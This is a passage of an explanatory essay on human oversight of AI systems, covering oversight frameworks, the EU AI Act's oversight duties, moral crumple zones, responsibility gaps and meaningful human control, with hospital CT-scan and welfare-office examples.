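In the summer of 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre, to work out what human oversight involves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework and defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to give particular people the job and train them for it. A hospital porter who happens to spot a strange result may save a life, but the hospital can't rely on that. Oversight aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task "sufficiently", which means some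 risk will remain, and the wording leaves open who decides how much is acceptable.

### The loop

One of the framework's examples is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. It highlights suspect regions, estimates the probability of bleeding in each scan and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist reads the scan, signs the report and alerts the surgeons if necessary. Gaube and colleagues call all of this the task layer, which also includes the hospital's protocols and IT systems. The oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has its own people, tools and rules.

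Oversight works as a control loop, like a thermostat. The overseer monitors the task, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes, then monitors again to see what the intervention changed.

Suppose the software gives a scan a low probability of bleeding. The radiologist monitors the software by comparing that score with the image, the patient's earlier scans and the referral note, which mentions a fall and blood-thinning drugs. They notice a thin bright rim inside the skull that the software has not highlighted. To assess the risk, they consider how likely the rim is to be blood, what would happen to the patient if a bleed went untreated, and how far to trust their own judgment at the end of a night shift. They decide to override the score rather than accept it or ask a colleague for a second opinion. They intervene by correcting the report, phoning the surgeons and logging the discrepancy.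 Then they check that the surgeons have the corrected report, and they examine the next low-scoring scan more closely.

The radiologist has two roles here, reading the scan and checking the software. The framework allows this because its layers consist of roles rather than individuals. Baum and Laux, who also contributed to the framework, are warier of combining the two roles. Distinguishing them is useful even when one person does both. A hospital adds nothing by relabeling its radiologists' ordinary reading as "oversight", whereas logging the discrepancy is extra work that helps other patients.

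### One case at a time, or many together

Real-time oversight means correcting a single output before it does harm. Gaube and colleagues think effective oversight often needs at least two more layers. In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers look for patterns across many cases, typically every week or month and after any incident or software update. In compliance oversight, compliance officers and regulators check the system against the law, its contracts and its approved uses.

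Systemic oversight can reveal problems that are invisible in any single case. Suppose a hospital scans 100 patients with bleeding each month, ten radiologists share them equally, and the software misses 5 of the bleeds. After the hospital replaces a scanner, the software misses 10. Each radiologist now comes across a missed bleed every month instead of every two months, which hardly anyone would recognise as a trend. A safety officer who pools the reports sees the monthly total double. At the old miss rate, 10 or more misses would occur by chance in only about 3% of months, so the officer has good reason to investigate.

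The same loop then runs more slowly. The safety officer asks whether the new scanner explains the misses and how many patients they affect. A governance committee may restrict the software to the old scanners until its developer has retrained it. In the compliance layer, a regulator who receives reports of serious harm judges them against the software's approved uses, not the department's preferences, and can demand retraining or withdraw approval. The framework defines compliance monitoring as a real-time activity, but its CT example relies on scheduled audits and reviews after serious incidents. The example is more realistic, since no regulator watches scans as they come in.

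Periodic oversight comes too late for the patient in the scanner now. It also depends on real-time oversight for its information, because the safety officer's total includes only the misses that somebody caught and logged. If the radiologists become careless and catch only half of the 10 misses, the total drops back to 5 and looks normal, while five patients a month go home with undetected bleeds. A hospital can guard against this by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of scans without seeing the software's output.

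### Three senses of "effective"

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this.

The least demanding is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Radiologists can do this fairly easily because they know how to read scans without software. But they have to know the software has failed. If a network fault keeps scans from reaching the AI server, a missing alert may look like an all-clear.

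Error detection requires more of the overseer, who has to recognise a wrong output while the system appears to be working normally. The most demanding sense is synergy, in which the person overrides the system when it is wrong and relies on it when it is right, so that the two together achieve better results than either would alone.

A person overseeing a system can detect many of its errors and the pair can still fall short of synergy. Suppose the software alone finds 92 of 100 bleeds and a radiologist alone finds 90. When they work together, the radiologist catches 4 of the 8 bleeds that the software missed but wrongly dismisses 5 that it found, so together they find 91. Although the radiologist caught half of the software's misses, one more patient has an undetected bleed than if the software had worked alone.

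Whether oversight reduced harm in this example depends on the comparison, which the definition doesn't specify. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, the relevant alternative is a radiologist working alone, and 91 is better than 90. For a regulator deciding whether to require an overseer, the alternative is the software alone, and 91 is worse than 92. A full comparison would also count false alarms, which can lead to needless treatment.

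### What has to be in place

An overseer can fail at several points between the system's error and its correction, and the framework lists five preconditions for success.

The information must be available while the radiologist can still act on it. For example, if the software discarded several blurred images before calculating its score, the radiologist needs to know that. The radiologist must also notice the information, which is difficult if the warning is a small grey icon on a crowded screen. Then they have to interpret it correctly. Calcium deposits can look much like blood on a CT scan, and a score of 0.6 means little to someone who doesn't know how often scans with that score turn out to show a bleed.

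The other two preconditions concern intervention. The overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, a correct understanding of the situation and willingness. A junior radiologist with formal permission to overrule the software may still not dare to if the head of department chose it. The intervention must also be feasible in the circumstances. Suspending the software may be the right response to a run of errors, but it is hardly feasible on a night when the department has too few staff to manage without it.

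The list is useful mainly because each failure needs a different remedy. A radiologist whose screen hides the discarded images needs a better screen rather than training, but a better screen won't help one who is afraid of the head of department.

Gaube and colleagues compare monitoring to signal detection, the problem of picking out a faint signal from noise. The overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. The amount needed depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. A radiologist should act on fairly weak signs of bleeding if a missed bleed could kill the patient and a false alarm would take up ten minutes of a surgeon's time. But if the radiologist calls about every faint shadow, surgeons will eventually stop hurrying to respond.

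### Four conditions, and a failure of each

An earlier account starts from the overseer rather than the process. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For each condition, there are cases in which an overseer lacks only that one and fails.

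Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a radiologist spots the missed bleed and corrects the report, but the emergency department's screens still show the software's original result and the doctors there act on it. Correcting the report was what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", as is pressing a broken stop button.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it. For example, software that detects bleeding may perform poorly on patients who have recently had brain surgery. A radiologist who has not been told this may accept the software's all-clear despite having the power to overrule it.

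Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. This overseer may know exactly what to look for and have a working stop button, but not be paying attention when they need to press it. Self-control doesn't require long deliberation, since a person who hits a stop button by reflex to save a factory worker from a robot still has it.

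An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. A racist overseer who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly lacks such intentions, despite having all the power, knowledge and self-control that the job requires. A less extreme case is a radiologist who is paid by the scan and has decided that low scores aren't worth checking.

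These cases give good reason to think that each condition is necessary, provided that "effective" means reliably effective. The qualification is needed because even a malicious overseer may prevent some harm by accident.

It is less clear that the four conditions are enough. Sterz and colleagues count knowledge as sufficient when the overseer knows enough to achieve the relevant objectives, which makes it very hard to refute the claim that the conditions are enough. If a well-meaning, alert radiologist with full authority keeps missing bleeds, one can always conclude that they didn't know enough. The vagueness is intentional and seems reasonable, because different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power. But it makes the conditions more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for certifying that it works, so the hospital still has to count missed bleeds to find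 out whether a radiologist is effective.

The two accounts fit together well. The framework's preconditions about information divide epistemic access into stages, and those about intervention mostly concern causal power, though willingness corresponds to intentions. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both accounts, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Is an effective overseer a responsible one?

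Sterz and colleagues also claim that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. They define a person as morally responsible for something if and only if the person has the power to affect it, sufficient knowledge, and the ability to choose an action and follow through. Those are the first three conditions of effectiveness, and fitting intentions are the fourth, so the claim follows from their definitions.

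The claim is therefore true by definition, so the question is whether the definition matches what people ordinarily mean by moral responsibility. Suppose a conscientious radiologist puts aside a bulletin about the software's trouble with post-surgical patients, meaning to read it later, then trusts an all-clear for such a patient and misses a bleed. The radiologist lacked the knowledge to be effective and, by the definition, wasn't responsible for the missed bleed either. Many people would disagree, because the radiologist could easily have read the bulletin. If they are right, an overseer can be responsible and well-intentioned but ineffective, and the equivalence fails.

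A defender of the formula could reply that the radiologist had all the power and knowledge they needed when they put the bulletin aside, so they were responsible for that choice, and any blame for the missed bleed comes from it. This saves the formula only by applying it to each moment separately. It doesn't establish who is responsible for the outcome, which is what the patient's family will ask.

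The equivalence is also hard to apply to teams. In the hospital with the new scanner, the radiologists logged individual misses without seeing the trend, the safety officer saw the trend but could not suspend the software, and the committee could suspend it but relied on the others for information. Together they may have protected patients well, although none of them met all the conditions alone. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions. They leave out group responsibility for simplicity, but say they could adapt the definition to include it. That adaptation seems essential for large systems.

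The claim may be most useful for ruling out unfair blame. If a hospital gives a radiologist no training on the software and thirty seconds per scan, it cannot fairly blame the radiologist for errors nobody could have caught under those conditions. This is a moral point, and Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their definition as a blueprint for legal responsibility.

### What the AI Act asks of providers

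The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated version of July 2026, covers what the provider must build.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore not a substitute for meeting those requirements.

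Under paragraph 3, the measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the maker of the CT software could build in a warning about blurred images and instruct hospitals to reread a sample of scans every month.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

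- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

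Sterz and colleagues, who analysed a nearly final version of the Act, match points (a) and (c) to epistemic access and points (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have no real counterpart, since the law regulates conduct rather than motives, though the threat of fines may also influence motives. They also criticise the list as a loose collection that mixes concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as a proper understanding of the system's limitations. The list mentions automation bias but omits exhaustion and other psychological problems. It covers the system's output but not its input, although a radiologist who doesn't know that a scan was blurred can't judge the resulting score.

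The word "enabled" also weakens paragraph 4. A provider can comply by making good oversight possible, even if no hospital practises it, because actual oversight depends on the deployer.

### What it asks of deployers

Article 26, as the EU adopted it in 2024, sets out the deployer's duties. Its first paragraph requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use a system according to the provider's instructions. The second requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the necessary support. The third leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

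The staffing rule depends heavily on how "necessary" is interpreted, because the Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per overseer. A welfare office with ten thousand files could name one caseworker as its overseer, send them on a course and claim to have complied. A court would then have to decide whether the support was adequate.

Several other paragraphs require what the control loop needs. Under paragraph 4, deployers that control the input data must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Paragraph 5 requires all deployers to monitor the system and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Under paragraph 6, they must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six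 months. These duties resemble systemic oversight, although the Act doesn't use the term.

The remaining paragraphs have less to do with overseers. For example, employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and deployers of many systems that help make decisions about people must inform those people. Under paragraph 10, however, police who use facial recognition on recorded footage may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone based solely on the system's output.

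The staffing rule matters more now because the EU weakened a more general duty in 2026. Article 4 had required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff had enough understanding of AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, instead requires organisations to take measures to support the development of that understanding. According to its recitals, stringent obligations did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small companies.

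An organisation that meets all of these duties may still break the GDPR's Article 22 on automated decisions, because a supervisor who studies monthly figures has no part in the decision about any particular claimant.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

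Although this requirement appears in an article on oversight, it is a gate because nothing can happen without the two confirmations. But the two people only have to decide who the person on the camera is, not whether the police should arrest that person.

The value of a second check depends on the two checkers working "separately". If each accepts a false match one time in ten, and their errors are independent, both will accept it one time in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and copies it, the rate stays at one in ten. Even checkers who work apart will tend to make the same mistake when two faces look very alike, so the true rate is probably between these two figures. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

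The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty, and police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology. How much the rule protects people will therefore depend heavily on national legislation.

### New dates and missing standards

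None of these duties on high-risk systems apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the amending regulation, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed both dates. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The welfare office therefore has about a year to prepare, and the hospital with the CT software has about twenty months.

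The wording of Article 14 did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and that the European Union has only given itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people who think it demands too little of overseers could make the same complaint. The hospital's duties may still be reduced, because the European Union also gave the Commission the power to limit specific requirements where product-safety law already provides equivalent protection.

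Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. These standards are supposed to translate phrases like "effectively overseen" into specifications, and the law presumes that a provider who follows them complies with the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest, including anything on human oversight, were still in development. Sterz and colleagues point out that even after a standard is finished, courts will still have to decide what "effective" means, because the standard creates only a presumption of compliance.

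The Act also instructs the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Commission's overview of the Act highlights two sets of guidelines, one on prohibited practices and one on what counts as an AI system, but none on human oversight.

Until there is more guidance, it is unclear how an inspector would test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possibilities, from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that the CT software has an off switch and that the radiologists have attended a course. To find out whether the radiologists catch the software's errors, the inspector would need a test like the one with invented welfare files, using scans with known bleeds and wrong scores.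 Inspectors will be tempted to settle for the checklist because it is much cheaper, but it provides little evidence about whether oversight reduces harm.

### One concept for very different settings

Critics object that a single, general concept of oversight is too abstract and hides what matters in each setting. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that their account, like the AI Act, has this problem. The objection also applies to some extent to the Dagstuhl framework, as its own examples show.

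Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery as well as to CT scans. An instruction to "monitor and intervene" means something different in each case. An insulin pump adjusts a diabetic patient's dose through the night, and the main overseer is the patient, who may be asleep and will suffer the consequences of an error. An air traffic controller is a highly trained professional but cannot pause the task while planes are in the air. Switching everything off isn't safe either, so many organisations keep a basic backup system to get all the planes down. In hiring, software that scores video interviews may treat applicants unfairly if it transcribes their accents badly. Emergencies are rare, and the unfairness may become apparent only when somebody compares the scores of different groups.

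In the framework's defence, it provides a common set of questions and leaves the answers to people who know the setting. It includes a template for documenting who watches what, how often and with what powers. Users can change it, add to it or leave parts out, and Gaube and colleagues deliberately did not standardise how the four examples were completed. They think filling in the template properly takes experts in both the task and the technology. In the hiring example, the exercise showed that each of the two official overseers might leave a problem to the other.

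This is a good answer to the charge that the framework imposes one model on everyone. The evidence for its usefulness is still thin, since its creators completed the templates themselves and reported what they learned, but did not measure whether using them reduced harm. Because an organisation may leave out whatever seems irrelevant, it can also leave out the question it would answer worst. A hospital could complete every part of the template honestly without knowing how many missed bleeds a month should make it switch the software off. Radiologists, regulators and patients would have to agree on that number for head scans, and it would not apply to other fields such as air traffic control.

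## How oversight and determination relate to human agency

Whether human oversight or determination supports agency depends on what agency is and whose agency is at stake. For example, when a hospital decides how many missed bleeds a month it will tolerate, its patients bear the risk but rarely have a say. Careful oversight may protect these patients well without giving them more agency.

### Three accounts of agency

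The simplest account equates agency with the capacity to act intentionally. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, adopt a version of it, in which someone has agency if they can form an intention and carry it out. A caseworker who stops a disability payment because a hospital letter describes a recovery meets this standard, while one who presses the approve key by accident does not. But a caseworker who approves every recommendation to clear the queue by five o'clock also meets it, because they act intentionally and for a reason. Feng and colleagues wanted a definition broad enough to cover software, so they count anything that prompts an action as an intention. That suits their purpose, but it can't explain what is wrong with rubber-stamping.

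A more demanding account treats agency as autonomy, meaning that people govern themselves by reasons they endorse. The caseworker clearing the queue may believe that every claimant deserves a proper reading but approve the files without one because of a daily target, and so act on a reason they would not endorse.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a related theory, "guidance control", about when people are morally responsible for what they do. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains its two conditions. First, the way a person decides must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would usually lead them to do so. Someone with severe agoraphobia fails this condition if they see a stranger in the street who needs help, accept that they ought to go out, and still can't. Second, the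 way of deciding must be the person's own, not the product of manipulation or brainwashing.

People can be responsible for a decision without doing all the reasoning themselves. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random method and must answer for the result. Similarly, a caseworker who knows how often the software errs and chooses to follow it can be responsible for the consequences, even though the software decides each claim. A caseworker whose manager forbids disagreeing with the software is much less responsible.

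Engineers also speak of autonomy, but in a different sense. Feng and colleagues define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to run without its user's involvement. A program that does sums unattended all day has a lot of autonomy in this sense but very little agency, because it can do nothing else. Giving a machine more autonomy need not reduce a person's autonomy. For example, a claimant who gets a fully automated emergency payment within minutes may have more control over their life that week than one who waits for a caseworker.

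The third account concerns the feeling of being in control, which matters because people who don't experience an outcome as theirs may take less care over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers for their decisions can come to feel less responsible for the consequences. But the feeling is a poor guide to whether someone has control. A caseworker may feel in charge while pressing a button that changes nothing, or feel helpless while their complaints are getting the software repaired. It therefore makes sense that *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, combines questionnaires about drivers' experience of control with measures of what they did at the wheel.

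### Whose agency?

At least four parties can gain or lose agency when a welfare office introduces software. The decision-maker may judge claims or only process them. The overseer may be able to correct the software or only watch it. The affected person, here the claimant, may be able to influence what happens to them or only be told the result. The public can decide, through elections, legislation and the courts, what disability benefits are for and whether software should have any part in awarding them.

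Liu and Xu describe human agency as the power to define an AI system's goals and have final authority over crucial choices. They have the public partly in mind, and think society, rather than programmers, should decide whether a self-driving car prioritizes its passengers or pedestrians. A similar question for benefit software is how many payments it may wrongly stop for each one it wrongly continues. Whoever chooses the threshold in the software's settings answers that question, often without anyone outside the office knowing.

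Giving one party more agency can leave another with less. A caseworker with wide discretion has plenty of agency, but the claimant can't predict the caseworker's decision or plan around it. A strict rule passed by parliament carries out the public's choice but leaves the caseworker little to decide. A promise to "preserve human agency" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose agency is meant.

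Oversight requires an overseer with agency, because someone who can't judge or act can't oversee. Sterz and colleagues build this requirement into their four conditions, which include knowledge, causal power and self-control. Determination also requires a decision-maker who can judge. Neither practice requires the claimant to have any agency.

The precondition can weaken without any visible sign. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the clinician has absorbed the system's way of recognising a dangerous decline, and relies on it even when overriding an alert. The clinician still acts for reasons and probably feels in control. Medical training also shapes what doctors notice, and this is not usually taken to mean that they can't judge. But this clinician's judgement comes partly from the system it is supposed to check, so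 the two are more likely to miss the same things.

Agency is also a purpose of both practices, since they are supposed to preserve people's ability to shape what happens to them. But oversight has other purposes too. Under the AI Act, it is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and rights, and a hospital can halve its missed bleeds without giving anyone more say. Determination is more closely linked to agency, because a person who determines a matter exercises agency in doing so. But that person is the official, and the claimant gains agency only if the official listens.

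A badly designed role can even damage the agency of the person who holds it.

### Blame without power

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator is a "moral crumple zone" because, as the nearest human, they take the blame for a failure over which they had only limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

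Elish's most recent case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to brake instead. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

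The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against operator complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Elish writes that Uber's software disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, and that the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was likely not at fault. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

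Vasquez could have braked. At 45 miles an hour, 5.6 seconds is more than 110 metres of road, so an attentive driver might well have avoided the crash. Her case is better described as disproportionate blame than as pure scapegoating. Uber removed the automatic safeguard and gave one person, working alone, a job that people are known to do badly, yet she received the criminal sentence and much of the public blame.

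The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, illustrates how rules can lead to the same result. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Elish points out that under the certification standards, an autopilot functions correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot had not failed, so the failure could only be the pilot's. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but this plane still had the old ones.

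Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered none. The fault came to light slowly, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the press took up the story. Elish infers that crumple zones are more likely to form right after a widely publicised accident, and where the operator knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and their mostly American press coverage, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

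*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) links the problem especially to human-in-the-loop requirements that amount to rubber-stamping. For example, if a newspaper discovers that a welfare office cut off seriously ill people, it will find on every decision the name of the caseworker who signed it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests looking for such roles before anything goes wrong. If the person lacks the authority to halt an action, the tools to change it, access to the relevant information or the time to step in, the organisation has assigned responsibility by "proximity rather than control". It should move the responsibility to whoever already has those controls. In the welfare office, that is probably the manager who set the daily target.

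### When nobody seems responsible

A different worry is that nobody may deserve the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* recounts that Andreas Matthias first raised this worry about machines that learn. People normally blame a machine's failure on those who designed, owned or controlled it, because they set how it would operate. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that none of them set. In Matthias's view, society must either accept that nobody is responsible for some of what these machines do or give up their benefits.

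*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that people often cannot control or predict systems that learn. The second is that a person is responsible for what an AI system does only if people can sufficiently control and predict it. It follows that when they can't, nobody is responsible. The second premise seems too strong. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open can neither control nor predict whom the tiger attacks, but is plainly responsible for the attack. An office that buys unpredictable software and lets it stop payments has made a similar choice.

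The case for responsibility gaps is stronger when knowledge is divided between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who understand an autonomous weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its behaviour. The same could happen with benefit software if its developers know that it handles fluctuating illnesses badly and expect caseworkers to compensate, while the caseworkers believe that it handles them well. One can reply that the developers should have warned the office, or that the office should have asked, so they share the blame and there is no gap. Philosophers still disagree about whether true responsibility gaps exist.

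The dispute matters less once one distinguishes between the things people want when they hold someone responsible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a panel that finds an HR executive "responsible" for discriminating against a job applicant. The panel might mean that he deserves blame, that he has to explain his decision, or that the decision reflects his values. A claimant whose payment has stopped needs an explanation much more urgently than someone to blame. Before the payment stops, the worst gap is what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls an active responsibility gap, where nobody is in a position to prevent the harm.

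Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that whoever sets an AI agent to work should have to answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. This closes the gap in explanation without assuming that anyone behaved badly. They also prefer the term "control gap", which organisations close by building systems with an acceptable level of risk rather than by finding someone to blame after harm occurs.

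### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to prevent such gaps is the idea of meaningful human control. The advocacy group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to Liu and Xu, and diplomats soon adopted it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave a philosophical account of it five years later. They treat the machine as part of people's decision-making process and adapt Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to the whole process. A person's presence is not enough, since an operator may only be able to press a button when a light comes on. Even someone who makes a real difference to the outcome may misunderstand what the machine can do.

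Their condition of tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow its form from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were different. Suppose the legislature's reason for paying disability benefit is to support people who are too ill to work. Software that tracks this reason meets two conditionals:

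- if a claimant were too ill to work, the software would not recommend stopping the payment;
- if the claimant were no longer too ill to work, it would.

Both must hold across a wide range of realistic circumstances, though not with perfect reliability. An accurate system can fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. It gave good results but failed when shown a husky in the snow. Benefit software could likewise learn to associate missed medical reviews with recovery. It might be right nine times in ten but still wrongly classify a claimant as recovered when she missed a review because she was in hospital.

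Tracking also requires the system's behaviour to change when people's reasons do. If parliament decided that a few weeks of part-time work should no longer count against a claimant, the system's recommendations would have to change too. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with control in classical engineering, which is mainly a causal relation between a controller and a machine. Tracking depends on whether the system's behaviour aligns with human reasons, so a system can meet this condition with nobody operating it.

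The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person may have acted long before the harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of responsible choices at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink. A pilot who will have to rely on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers should make that check possible. Tracing is therefore meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who must answer for it.

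Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account requires neither a gate nor a switch. They reject the view that a human must initiate each attack, and they allow that highly autonomous weapons might one day be under meaningful human control. They doubt, however, that existing ones could be under such control in the disorder of a battlefield. They also recommend changing the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving automated vehicles separate lanes. A welfare office could similarly keep claimants with fluctuating illnesses out of the software.

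### Objections to meaningful human control

The definition of tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the uncomfortable consequence that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly culpable. They argue that meaningful control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good. This is consistent, but it means that managers could have meaningful control over software that cuts their office's spending by following their wishes perfectly and ignoring the claimants'.

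Herman Veluwenkamp proposes that systems track the reasons that count for or against an action, whether or not those reasons motivate anyone. This excludes the unlawful attack, but Veluwenkamp points out that if a reason applies to everyone equally, a system that responds to it isn't thereby under any particular person's control. Baum and colleagues answer that reasons bind people through their roles. A duty of confidentiality may rest on universal grounds, but it binds a researcher as a member of a particular institution. They concede that this limits the theory to cases where someone occupies such a role. In the welfare office, the caseworker does, and that role plausibly includes a duty to hear the claimant. If so, the claimant's reasons count, but only through the caseworker's duty.

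Reasons can also conflict across time. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each refusal it sends is reasonable, since the slot is taken or the request came late, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, whom the leader is committed to supporting. The agent tracks the immediate reasons and misses the long-term commitment. Inspecting single decisions won't reveal this pattern, so the leader has to state the commitment in advance, review the decisions together afterwards and revise the instructions.

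Kozlovski objects that reasons may not settle what to do. A caseworker may face a file in which the evidence of illness and of recovery is evenly balanced, or can't be compared on one scale. The software will still produce a recommendation, but nobody's reasons will explain why it recommended stopping the payment rather than continuing it. This is a serious problem for tracking, but perhaps also the best argument for combining it with human determination. When reasons don't settle the matter, somebody has to take a position and answer for it, and an official can do that in a way that software can't. The difficulty is getting the software to identify these files and pass them to an official.

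A more practical complaint is that the concept is vague. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Kozlovski notes that it is unclear whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or grasping its inner logic, and that the conditions are deliberately vague so that people can adapt them to each setting. This makes them hard to enforce, but they can still guide an inquiry. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research that applied tracking and tracing in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, and proposes similar interviews about AI agents that prepare changes to live software. Interviewers would ask, for example, when people believe human approval is required. A welfare office could ask its caseworkers, its managers and the software's developers the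 same question in an afternoon. If their answers differed, the office would have found a gap before it affected a claimant.

### One claim under four arrangements

Comparing several ways one office could handle the same claim makes the differences between determination, oversight and agency clearer. Suppose the claimant who missed a medical review was in hospital at the time, but this isn't in her file.

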